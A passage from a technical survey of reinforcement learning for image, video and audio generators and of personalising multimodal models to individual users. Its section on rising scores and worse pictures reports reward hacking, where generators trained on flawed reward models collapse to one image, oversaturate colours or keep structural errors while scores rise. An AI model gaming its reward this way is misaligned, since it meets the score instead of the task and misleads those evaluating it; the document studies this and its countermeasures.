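The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The vector $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's current estimate of the noise in the picture, so the third term removes a little extra noise, and the fourth adds fresh random noise $\xi$. For small steps the two amounts balance, so in theory the mix of pictures that the model produces stays the same, although individual pictures change. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so the computer can calculate its probability.

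The training itself uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that developers also apply to language models. The generator makes a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt, and each picture gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four pictures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every step that produced the first picture more likely and every step that produced the last one less likely, but limits how far one update can move any step's probability. A drift penalty, which here amounts to the squared difference between the new and old velocities, can keep the model near its starting point.

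Liu and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On GenEval, where an object detector checks whether images match prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Accuracy at writing requested text on signs rose from 59% to 92%. The training prompts came from the same templates as the GenEval test, but accuracy also rose from 64% to 90% on kinds of object left out of training. After training on images of two to four objects, the model's accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

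Too little randomness makes the pictures in a group nearly alike, which slows learning, while too much degrades them so badly that they all score zero. The number of steps matters less. Liu and colleagues generated their training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, because rough pictures are good enough for comparison.

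### Sharing out credit, and a return to weighting

GRPO gives every step in generating a picture the same advantage, even though early steps set the layout and late steps refine the texture. If a picture has a good layout but smeared faces, the model is either rewarded for the bad late steps or penalized for the good early ones. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers that followed *Flow-GRPO*, many of them on this problem. A flow model can roughly estimate the final picture from any half-finished one, so DenseGRPO scores the estimates before and after a step and credits the step with the difference. TreeGRPO lets several pictures share their first steps and then branch, so any difference in their scores must come from the steps after the branch. This made training 2.4 times faster.

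A more radical group of methods gives up on single steps. The ordinary denoising loss, suitably weighted, yields a lower bound on the log-probability of a finished picture (the evidence lower bound, or ELBO), apart from a constant. Developers can therefore use the loss as a stand-in for the probability they can't compute. Advantage Weighted Matching, one of these methods, trains the model on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\; A_i\, \big\|v_\theta(x_t^{(i)}, t) - (\epsilon - x_0^{(i)})\big\|^2$$

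This is almost the same as the reward-weighted training of 2023, with two differences. The model keeps generating new pictures to learn from, and below-average pictures get a negative weight, which pushes the model away from them. The sampling steps don't need to be random, because different starting noise already provides variety.

Liu, He and Li report that this method trains 24 times faster than *Flow-GRPO*, and that a related one, DiffusionNFT, raised the same Stable Diffusion model's GenEval score to 98% in 1,000 training steps. They give the model's starting score as 24%, where Liu and colleagues measured 63%, so the two gains aren't comparable. They also describe a systematic comparison in which the choice of probability estimate mattered far more than the choice of reinforcement learning formula. *Flow-GRPO*'s central idea, the conversion to random steps, may therefore prove unnecessary,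 at least for images.

### Video: picture, motion and prompt

A crisp clip in which nothing moves can get a high score from a model that judges frames one at a time. VideoAlign, a set of reward models trained on human comparisons of generated videos, therefore gives three scores, for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Xue and colleagues used it to train HunyuanVideo, an open video generator. They standardise each score within the group before adding:

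$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_i^k - \mu^k}{\sigma^k}$$

with $\mu^k$ and $\sigma^k$ the group's mean and standard deviation for score $k$. An invented group of four clips shows why.

| Clip | Picture quality | Motion | Plain sum | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, almost still | 7 | 0.2 | **7.2** | 0.07 |
| Average picture, some motion | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.45 |
| Blurred, stiff motion | 5 | 0.4 | 5.4 | −1.86 |
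| Average picture, lively motion | 6 | 0.8 | 6.8 | **1.34** |

The picture scores vary over a wider range, so they dominate a plain sum, which then rewards the still clip. Standardising the scores makes both qualities count equally, but dividing by a very small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Pref-GRPO, another method in the survey, avoids this by comparing outputs in pairs.

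Training on the first two scores raised the visual quality score from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report gains of 56% and 181%, but these percentages mean little because a score fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero. They left out the third score, match to the prompt, because it was unstable. When the generator started from a user's still image, they trained on motion quality alone, since the image already determines most of the appearance and content.

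Xue and colleagues also had human artists compare outputs, because a model can score higher on the reward it was trained to maximise without making better videos. The artists judged outputs for 200 video prompts, 200 prompts with a starting image and 240 image prompts, and preferred the trained models in all three tests. Liu, He and Li describe a simpler reward that combined a detector's confidence that a video showed a person with a measure of how well the video matched the prompt. Human raters chose the resulting videos over the original model's 73% of the time. Generated people are often malformed, so when the detector fails to recognise one, the video probably has a real defect.

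Some developers prefer to check motion against physics. PhysRVG simulates how a ball should bounce and penalises videos where the ball moves differently. Liu, He and Li call such rewards inherently resistant to hacking because physical laws can't be fooled. However, a model could still exploit errors in the software that tracks the ball through the video, and the reward doesn't check anything else in the scene.

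### Speech and music

Some sound generators produce audio tokens one after another, as a language model produces words, so the original formulas apply directly. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which Alibaba released in 2025, one part composes the answer and a speech decoder turns it into audio tokens. The developers generated alternative readings of the same text, ranked them by word error rate and by mistakes in pausing at punctuation, and trained the decoder with DPO on pairs of better and worse readings. A later stage of ordinary fine-tuning on particular voices was meant to make the speech more natural.

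These automatic rankings are a good way to stop a decoder from skipping words or running sentences together, but they cover only part of prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech). A flat voice that pronounces every word and pauses at every comma would get a perfect score, as would a voice that stresses "train" instead of "four" in "the train leaves from platform four, not five". Ranking readings for stress or warmth requires listeners, or a reward model trained on listeners' choices, and people may disagree about warmth.

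Flow-based speech generators need the same kind of adaptation as flow-based image generators. Liu and colleagues mention one text-to-speech system that gets its randomness by predicting a spread as well as a velocity, which requires retraining the original model. FlowSE-GRPO, which cleans up noisy recordings, balances automatic measures of speech quality, intelligibility and distortion. The singing generator YingMusic-Singer is trained with rewards for pitch, rhythm and similarity to the intended voice. These measures and rewards all compare the output with something definite, such as a clean recording or a written melody.

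A request for "a relaxing piano piece" has no such standard. MusicRL, a Google project from 2024, tried both kinds of reward on MusicLM, a text-to-music model that works with audio tokens. One version learned from automatic scores for audio quality and match to the prompt. Another learned from 300,000 comparisons made by users of a public version of MusicLM. Listeners preferred both to the original, and preferred a version trained on one reward and then the other to either. MusicRL also found that audio quality and match to the prompt explained only part of listeners' preferences. The rest may come from musical qualities that weren't scored or from differences in taste between listeners. A single reward model can learn those qualities but not the differences in taste.

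### Rising scores, worse pictures

Reward hacking was visible early. *PRDP* (2024) describes a model trained with the 2023 reinforcement learning method on prompts naming 45 common animals, using an aesthetic score based only on the image. By the end of training, the model ignored the prompt and produced much the same image for every animal.

Liu and colleagues measured subtler damage by training with and without the drift penalty, then testing on general prompts unrelated to the reward. DeQA and ImageReward are automatic scores for picture quality and human preference.

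| Training reward | Drift penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object placement | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object placement | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text on signs | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

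Training on object placement or text without the penalty made ordinary pictures much worse. Training on PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, seems to do no harm in the table, probably because PickScore measures much the same thing as the other two scores. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced almost identical pictures.

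This loss of variety would happen even with a flawless reward model. The reward is an average over individual pictures, so a model gets the highest possible score by producing the same top-scoring picture every time it sees a given prompt. Only the drift penalty, or some other term that depends on the outputs as a group, counteracts this.

Training on a general preference score can also make images less realistic. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as tokens instead of denoising them, so this failure isn't limited to diffusion models. GPT-4o rated the results of the 7-billion-parameter version on scales where higher is better. GDino is a reward from an object detector, and ArtifactReward is their proposed remedy.

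| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

HPS training made the pictures prettier but less realistic, with oversaturated colours and vivid backgrounds. However, the same reward raised the realism of the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, from 0.36 to 0.45, perhaps because its pictures had been poor enough to improve in every way. Xue and colleagues saw the same contrast between a weak model and a strong one. HPS training improved Stable Diffusion 1.4 on every measure they used, but it lowered the GenEval score of FLUX, a much better generator, from 0.659 to 0.561 and gave its pictures an "oily" look.

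Every reward that Hong and colleagues tried also led to structural errors such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, one unflawed and one visibly flawed, and checked which the reward models scored higher. HPS scored the unflawed picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, and the widely used LAION aesthetic score in only 42%, so it usually scored the flawed picture higher.

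That result makes the *Flow-GRPO* table less reassuring. Liu and colleagues checked for reward hacking with measures that include the aesthetic score, ImageReward and DeQA, and DeQA judged 51% of the pairs correctly. Steady scores on these measures show that colour, sharpness and general appeal survived training, but they can't rule out errors such as hands with the wrong number of fingers.

### Countermeasures

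The drift penalty is the standard remedy, and the *Flow-GRPO* results are good evidence that it works. But it slows training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts. The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the larger of two generators made high-quality pictures at a weight of 10, while the smaller one broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight took a separate run of 32 hours of computing on a top-end graphics processor. Xue and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference and left it out by default. They did, however, start all the pictures for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise always led to reward hacking when they trained on video.

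Combining rewards helps when they have different weaknesses. Adding CLIP, a measure of how well a picture matches its caption, to HPS raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.687 and made its pictures look more natural. In the Janus-Pro experiments, adding the object detector restored realism to slightly above its starting level, but the overly strong colours and structural errors remained because neither reward penalised them.

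ArtifactReward targets the errors directly. Hong and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of "no" as the reward. A program improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled examples. The reward picked the picture without artifacts in 80% of the test pairs. As the table shows, adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetic score somewhat. The test of the trained generators relied on an AI judge. The reward is also wrong about one pair in five, so a generator could still exploit its errors in a longer training run.

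To make generated pictures more varied, researchers have begun to reward groups of pictures. DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures for a prompt into clusters and gives each picture a bonus of $\lambda$ divided by the size of its cluster. If six of eight pictures show a zebra from the side and two show it from the front, each side view gets a bonus of $\lambda/6$ and each front view $\lambda/2$. Liu, He and Li report that this raised a standard measure of variety by 13–18% without reducing quality.

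Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the idea a general form. They object that the usual penalty restrains the steps by which a model makes pictures, when what matters is the collection of pictures it ends up making. A model could change its steps and still produce the same collection, and the penalty would punish it anyway. Their method keeps a penalty on the steps for stability and adds a term to each picture's reward:

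$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}(x) = r(x) + \lambda\, r_{\mathcal{R}}(x; p)$$

where $p$ is the model's current distribution of pictures. In the simplest version, $r_{\mathcal{R}}(x; p) = -\,z(x)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}[z(x')]$, with $z(x)$ a vector that describes how a picture looks. A picture loses reward to the extent that it resembles the model's other pictures for the same prompt. Another version compares the pictures with the original model's. On object placement and text, the method matched the best rewards of models with the usual penalty and produced up to 29% more variety, for very little extra computing. More variety isn't always an improvement, since a model can also vary by making different mistakes, so the comparison at equal reward is the important one.

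Most of this evidence comes from automatic scores. One exception in the survey is Adv-GRPO, whose images people preferred to *Flow-GRPO*'s more than 70% of the time. Adv-GRPO replaces the fixed reward model with a network that learns to tell real photographs from generated images and keeps learning as the generator improves. *PAST* (August 2026) still described reward hacking in image generators as unresolved.

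### Whose taste the score contains

The datasets behind HPS and PickScore don't link choices to the age, country or background of the labellers and volunteers who made them, so nobody can tell from the data how a different group of people would have chosen. The scores that developers call general aesthetic scores reflect the average choice of these particular people, who compared pairs of pictures from the generators available at the time. People may also favour bright colours more in a quick side-by-side comparison than in a picture they see every day.

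Training then amplifies any bias in the score, as it did with the 60/40 split in the first section. Under the same assumptions, if 55% of raters prefer the more vivid of two versions, vivid pictures would outnumber muted ones by more than seven to one. A user who likes muted pictures could ask for them in the prompt, but a model that has collapsed into one style may no longer follow that request well.

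A shared score would be easier to defend if it penalised defects that almost everyone dislikes and allowed for differences in style. HPS does nearly the opposite. It doesn't reliably distinguish a sound tennis racket from a warped one, yet it pushes generators firmly towards strong colour. Better detection of artifacts can correct the first fault without any reference to taste, but the bias towards strong colour is harder to correct. D²-Align, another method in the survey, looks for a direction inside the reward model that corresponds to stylistic bias and removes it, so that only "genuine quality" counts. Someone still has to decide where quality ends and style begins, and reasonable people would disagree about a photograph with deep shadows or a deliberately crude drawing.

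## Training experiments: fitting multimodal models to one user

Researchers have begun to build image generators fitted to individual users, and models that fit their answers about images to the person asking. A preference score shared by all users has to count deep shadows in a photograph as either a merit or a fault. A generator fitted to one user can instead use deep shadows or softer, more uniform light depending on what that user likes.

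### Three meanings of personalisation

In image generation, "personalisation" usually means recognising and redrawing a particular thing. A user supplies a few photographs of their own dog or mug, and the developer fine-tunes the generator until an invented word, $V^*$, stands for it. *DreamBoothDPO* (2025) describes the method, which applies the ordinary denoising loss to those photographs with the prompt "a photo of a $V^*$". If the photographs show the user's dog, the prompt "a $V^*$ on a beach" should then produce an image of that dog on a beach.

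Personalisation can also mean imitating a style, such as the look of a watercolour the user uploads, or satisfying a preference, such as giving someone who asks for a castle the kind of castle picture they tend to like. Only satisfying a preference is personal alignment. A generator can draw the user's dog accurately but in colours they hate, and a designer may need a style they dislike because a client has asked for it.

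The literature often blurs these meanings of "personalization". *DreamBoothDPO* applies preference training to reproducing a particular subject, such as a dog or a mug, so a method can use DPO for "personalized generation" without modelling anyone's taste. *Steering Guidance for Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats style and human preference as separate tasks, but measures preference with PickScore, which pools many people's choices. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) argues that the field has concentrated on reproducing subjects and missed how individuals see and stylise their world.

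*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses "personalized" even more loosely. Its reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex, takes a prompt and two pictures or videos, chooses criteria to suit them, and picks a winner. For a video full of physical contact, it might add a criterion for plausible motion. But its input contains nothing about the user, so it gives the same verdict on the same pair whether the user likes vivid colours or muted ones. It is still a generic reward model, though adapting to the prompt and content may make it a better judge.

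### Comments on a few images

In *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), users write comments on a small set of images, explaining what they like and dislike. A single like or dislike couldn't show, for example, that someone likes an image's cool colours but dislikes that it is pixel art. A vision-language model turns the comments into two lists of visual attributes, such as "gloomy" or "rough brushstrokes".

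ViPer adds these lists to the user's request without retraining the generator. If $E$ is the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, $c$ the prompt, and $V_+$ and $V_-$ the liked and disliked attributes, the generator receives

$$E(c) + \beta\,\big(E(V_+) - E(V_-)\big)$$

instead of $E(c)$. Each denoising step also gets a push towards the liked attributes and away from the disliked ones. Here $\beta$ is a strength setting, which the user can move from 0 (no personalisation) to 1.

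No existing dataset paired people's comments with their tastes, so Salehi and colleagues simulated 5,000 people, gave each an average of 50 liked and disliked attributes, and had GPT-4 write their comments. They then fine-tuned the vision-language model on these comments.

Twenty real people then tested ViPer, each commenting on 8 to 20 images. For about 15 prompts, each participant ranked eight pictures, one of them personalised for them. When the other seven came from the ordinary generator, participants ranked their own picture first 86.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice. That figure is hard to interpret because the personalised picture differed from seven others all made the same way.

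The other test, in which the seven alternatives had been personalised for other participants, is more informative. People still ranked their own picture first 65.4% of the time. The human study of FSPO lacked this comparison with a stranger's preferences, and the result is good evidence that ViPer captures individual taste as well as making pictures more striking. But the figure may be somewhat high, because participants had already put their tastes into words and some may have recognised the picture that matched their description. Salehi and colleagues had also tried to limit the overlap between participants' tastes, which makes strangers' pictures easier to reject.

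### Four choices from each user

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes nearly the opposite, that people can easily choose between pictures but struggle to describe their taste accurately. Its method, PPD, gives a vision-language model four of a user's past choices, each with its prompt, and takes the model's internal state as a user embedding. The embedding serves the same purpose as the hidden user vectors in text models. New layers in the image generator use it alongside the prompt.

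Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, except that the generator being trained receives the embedding and the reference model doesn't. The generator can therefore learn from two users who make opposite choices from the same pair.

Dang and colleagues trained PPD on Pick-a-Pic and tested it on 469 users, 192 of whom were new to the model. For each user, they made one picture with PPD and one with the untuned generator, Stable Cascade. GPT-4o, given four of the user's past choices, predicted which picture that user would prefer. It picked PPD's for 83% of the familiar users and 78% of the new ones, or 81% overall, though the abstract gives 76%. The gap between familiar and new users is small enough to be chance, so the method seems to work about as well for new users.

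GPT-4o, not users, judged these pictures. It matched real recorded choices 83% of the time, but only after Dang and colleagues had discarded pairs on which its answer changed with the order of the pictures. A bigger problem, as in the human study of FSPO, is that the untuned generator had no comparable preference training, so the win rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation.

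The right control is Diffusion-DPO trained on the same choices without the embedding. Dang and colleagues used this control in an experiment where three automatic scores stood in for users. PPD's pictures beat the control's 56% of the time on match to the prompt, 87% on aesthetic quality and 80% on HPS. This shows that one generator can serve several rewards, but the result may not carry over to people, because their choices are less consistent than an automatic score.

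Results from a newer method, *PIPE*, give another reason for caution. *PIPE* describes each user as a weighted mixture of a few basic types, much as LoRe does for text. It beat PPD in 63.2% of comparisons and SDXL, an untuned generator, in 66.2%. If wins followed the Bradley-Terry model, these figures would mean that PPD beats SDXL only about 53% of the time, far below the 81% in PPD's own test. This is a rough calculation, and PPD's test used a different generator.

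Bai and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and use each person's reward to guide it while it makes a picture. Their pictures won more often on personal preference than those from plain Stable Diffusion 3.5, but did not score consistently higher on generic quality. This is more reassuring than a high win rate alone because it suggests that the pictures suited the individual better without being better in general.

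Dang and colleagues and Salehi and colleagues both tried versions of describing the user's taste in the prompt, and found that the generator sometimes followed the taste and neglected the request. *Premier* (2026) adds that multimodal models overlook fine differences between pictures as a user's history grows longer. The method learns an embedding for each user directly and uses it to adjust the effect of each word in the prompt.

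Evidence from people is stronger for comments so far, although it comes from only 20 people. Comments also include the reasons someone liked a picture, so even a few can be very informative. Choices are less work for the user and can reveal tastes that the user can't put into words. A system could use both.

### Choosing which images to show

PPD takes whichever past choices it has. A system that can pick its own questions should learn faster, and Dang and colleagues suggest this as a next step. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, work out how to do it. They assume that a user's reward for a picture is a weighted sum of its features $\phi$, and that the user picks one of $K$ pictures with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The information that one choice gives about the weights is

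$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\phi_k\phi_k^{\top} - \bar\phi\,\bar\phi^{\top}, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\phi_k$$

The information from a user's choice is measured by the spread of the features among the pictures on the screen, so four nearly identical pictures give almost none. Schacht and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the total information, so a planner should make that total as large as possible. Before the user has chosen anything, the method treats every picture as equally likely to be chosen.

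For example, suppose pictures differ in brightness and detail, each scored +1 or −1. The system starts with an uncertainty (variance) of 1 about each of the user's weights for brightness and detail. It may ask the user eight questions, each a choice between two pictures.

| Eight comparisons | Uncertainty about brightness | Uncertainty about detail |
|---|---|---|
| Bright and detailed against bright and plain, 8 times | 1.00 | 0.11 |
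| Bright and detailed against dark and plain, 8 times | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bright and detailed against bright and plain, 4 times; against dark and detailed, 4 times | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bright and detailed against dark and plain, 4 times; bright and plain against dark and detailed, 4 times | **0.11** | **0.11** |

The first plan never tests brightness. The second changes both features together, so a user who loves brightness looks the same as one who loves detail. The third fixes this by testing one feature at a time, and someone designing the questions by hand would probably have chosen it. The last plan is better still, because every choice gives information about both features and its two kinds of comparison separate their effects.

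The calculation overstates the value of easy questions. If a user picks the bright picture 95% of the time, each choice gives only about a fifth of the information the formula predicts. An adaptive version of the method deals with this by replanning after each batch of choices.

Real pictures have many more features, and there are too many possible prompts to compare one by one. Schacht and colleagues instead choose how often each of four prompt-writing programs should use each word, so the search has a single best solution that a computer can find. In their main test, GPT-4.1-mini played users with ten different tastes, such as "futuristic" or "noir", and repeatedly picked one of four pictures. The learned weights predicted about 60% of its later choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level with as few as 60 choices, but when the pictures were random, it fell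 with less data.

The theory predicts this benefit, but the experiment had no human participants. A simulated user that follows one phrase represents a style more than a person's taste, and it doesn't tire of making choices. Few people would make 60 choices before getting their first picture unless they expected to use the generator a lot.

### Midjourney's profiles

Midjourney does persuade people to make that many choices. Users rank pairs of images on the website, then add `--p` to a prompt to turn on personalisation. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the generator normally fills gaps in a prompt to reflect its users' combined preferences. Personalisation uses the individual's preferences instead. A second setting, from 0 to 1,000, controls how strongly the user's profile affects the result.

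Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* announcement says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start, should be fairly stable by 200, and will still improve with 2,000. This is plausible, since the margin of error on a 60% preference falls from about 15 percentage points after 40 ratings to 7 after 200. But 200 ratings is 50 times as many as PPD uses. In *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, the writer Gwern Branwen, an early reviewer of the feature, called it "inefficient, noisy, and crude" but still recommended it. He thought that choosing more actively which image pairs users rate would help a great deal.

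Midjourney's personalisation began as an option, but Version 7 turned it on by default in 2025 and required users to build a profile first, according to TechRepublic's *Try Midjourney’s V7 AI Image Generator, Then Share Feedback*. Version 8.2, the default since July 2026, can still use the main Version 7 profile. In its *Version 8.2* announcement, Midjourney says the new version captures personal taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, but gives no measurements.

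Midjourney users can keep several profiles for different projects, so a profile doesn't have to represent one person. They can also build a "moodboard" from uploaded images, which is closer to imitating a style, and combine it with a profile. Midjourney's *Personalization* guide explains that each profile has a short code, and that anyone who has the code can generate pictures with that user's taste. Deleting a moodboard doesn't disable the codes already made from it, so a user can't fully take back a style they have shared.

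### Different answers about the same scene

Personalising an answer about a picture is a different task, because the picture stays the same while users need to know different things. *Aligning VLM Assistants with Personalized Situated Cognition* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken swing. A child who asks about it needs reassurance and a warning not to play on it, while a repairman needs advice on fixing it.

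The benchmark describes each user by five roles in five places, such as "child at home" and "member of the community". It has 20 users, made from 32 roles. GPT-4o generated scenes these users might come across and questions they might ask. A search engine supplied the photographs, and human annotators replaced about 1,000 poor ones in the test set. There are 12,000 training examples and 6,000 test examples, and each test example includes a description of what a good answer for that user would contain. GPT-4o, playing the user, scores answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, three of which concern the user's role, actions and feelings.

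Training goes as follows:

1. The vision-language model estimates how the user sees the situation and what the user would best do next.
2. Two copies of the model work together to write several candidate answers, one listing points to cover and the other writing the text.
3. A reward model picks the best candidate.
4. The vision-language model trains on the winning answers by ordinary fine-tuning.

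Li and colleagues gave the reward model examples of bad answers by using answers written for other people. For example, they used good advice for a teacher as a rejected answer for a student. When people ranked six candidate answers to each of 200 questions, the reward model picked their favourite 69% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 79% on the other. The first candidate written was their favourite only about 30% of the time.

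The average score rose from 3.75 for the original model to 4.15 after training. Stating the user's roles in the original model's prompt raised its score to 4.00, so more than 60% of the gain needed no training. The trained model did equally well on combinations of roles that were not in its training data. People agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 88% of 200 comparisons between the trained model and the original model with roles in its prompt.

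A newer version of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 4.10 without any information about the user. An answer can therefore score well by being generally good as well as by being personal, and a gain of a few tenths of a point could come from either kind of improvement. For example, an answer that says "don't use the swing, and here is how an adult can repair it" would serve both the child and the repairman fairly well.

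Li and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in more than their roles. One repairman might want a full list of parts and another a single sentence. The benchmark includes no real users, and its descriptions of good answers record what a repairman ought to want, which is closer to Gabriel's idea of a person's interests than to a preference. Fitting the answer to the role would still be worthwhile, because the wrong answer can do harm. A child given the repairman's answer might climb the frame with a spanner and get hurt, which is worse than annoying a repairman with the child's answer.

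### What images, voices and video reveal

Li and colleagues gave the assistant the user's roles in writing. A deployed assistant could often guess them from a child's voice or a toolbox beside the swing. This is the main difference between personalising a multimodal model and a text model. People choose what to type, but a photograph of a broken dishwasher also shows the kitchen, the medicines on the counter and perhaps a letter with an address on it. A voice gives hints about age, accent and mood. Video also shows how someone moves and who else lives in the house, including people who never agreed to take part.

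Most of this information describes who the user is, not what they like. Someone who sounds elderly may want slower speech, or may find it insulting. An assistant that treats a guess about who the user is as a preference is stereotyping, and the user may never find out why its answers changed. The assistant can more safely use the guess to decide what to ask, or to choose the more careful answer when a child might be asking, without storing the guess in a profile.

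Records of people's choices between pictures can also identify them. Dang and colleagues used a classifier to predict which of 300 users had made a set of four choices, based on the embeddings PPD makes from them. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. But Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and the embeddings include those prompts, so someone who keeps asking for anime characters is easy to recognise whatever pictures they prefer. Repeating the test with the same prompts for everyone would show how well the visual choices alone identify people. Either way, removing the user IDs from such records would not make them anonymous.

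These experiments on taste all used still images, and Dang and colleagues name video as future work. The methods should also work for video and audio, since a user can choose between two clips or two voices, though each choice would take longer.

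## Benchmarks and studies with real users: does personalisation help?

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own methods. *P-GenRM* (2026), a typical example, introduces a personal reward model and reports 65.2% accuracy at predicting choices, averaged over groups of similar users. This is the best result in its comparison. Researchers who were not testing a method of their own have found smaller and less reliable gains, and their tests help explain where personalisation works.

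### How much there is to gain

A personal model can beat a generic one only if users disagree with one another and are fairly consistent in their own choices. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the possible gain the "room for personalization". If a user would make the same choice 90% of the time when asked again, and a generic model already predicts their choice 85% of the time, even a perfect personal model can improve accuracy by only five percentage points.

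Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissented | How often the majority matched each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

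On P-SOUPS, the methods' results differed by as much as 36%. On TL;DR, all but one method did about equally well. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent, so on TL;DR a perfect personal model could improve on the majority vote by only 3 to 9 points.

The average also hid the results for one PersonalLLM user, whose choices matched the majority vote only 33% of the time. The generic reward model did poorly for that user too. A separate reward model for that user worked well, but it learned from thousands of choices. The method with the best average accuracy, which shares what it learns among users, only partly solved the problem. A developer who chooses a method by its average accuracy could therefore still serve the most unusual users badly.

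Personalisation also had side effects. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' choices after it had already been trained to recognise safe answers and sound reasoning. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it became better at predicting those choices, but its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, the scores barely changed. Some of the loss may come from fine-tuning on narrow, synthetic data rather than from fitting one person. Fine-tuning the same model on everyone's pooled choices would show how much of the loss comes from the data.

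### Generic models on the same data

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested seven personal reward models on PRISM, and a generic one outperformed them all. On the full test set, it predicted 64.5% of new participants' choices, compared with 62.7% for the best personal model and 56.5% for LoRe. (Their main results show a larger gap, 77.9% to 74.3%, but use only one choice from each of 139 people.) They attribute earlier papers' optimism to missing generic baselines, datasets that can't be compared, and published code that doesn't reproduce the reported results.

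Too little data per person seems a more likely explanation than too little variety among users, the problem Kang's theorem addresses. The new users in this test had made only 14 or 15 choices each on average, and a lack of variety is unlikely because PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries.

TL;DR was the exception, with LoRe reaching 82.6% and the generic model 73.7%. This seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that methods hardly differ on this dataset. However, a plain majority vote matched their five annotators at least 81% of the time. Rezk and colleagues' generic model had fewer than 200 million parameters, and a stronger generic model might have closed much of the gap without any information about the user.

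### Pairs that differ in personal fit

In most preference data, an answer may win because it suits the user or because it is better in general. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to separate the two. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, from an existing dataset that lists the points each user wanted an answer to cover, usually about five. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that covered these points and a rejected answer that avoided them. For example, one user who asked about a problem at work wanted the answer to cover communication with the supervisor. The preferred answer encouraged a structured conversation, and the rejected one gave narrowly technical advice.

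Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the user's own points, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The two were much closer on general quality. For helpfulness, for instance, the preferred answers averaged at least 4.9 and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models and leading language models could pick the preferred answer:

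| Judge | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

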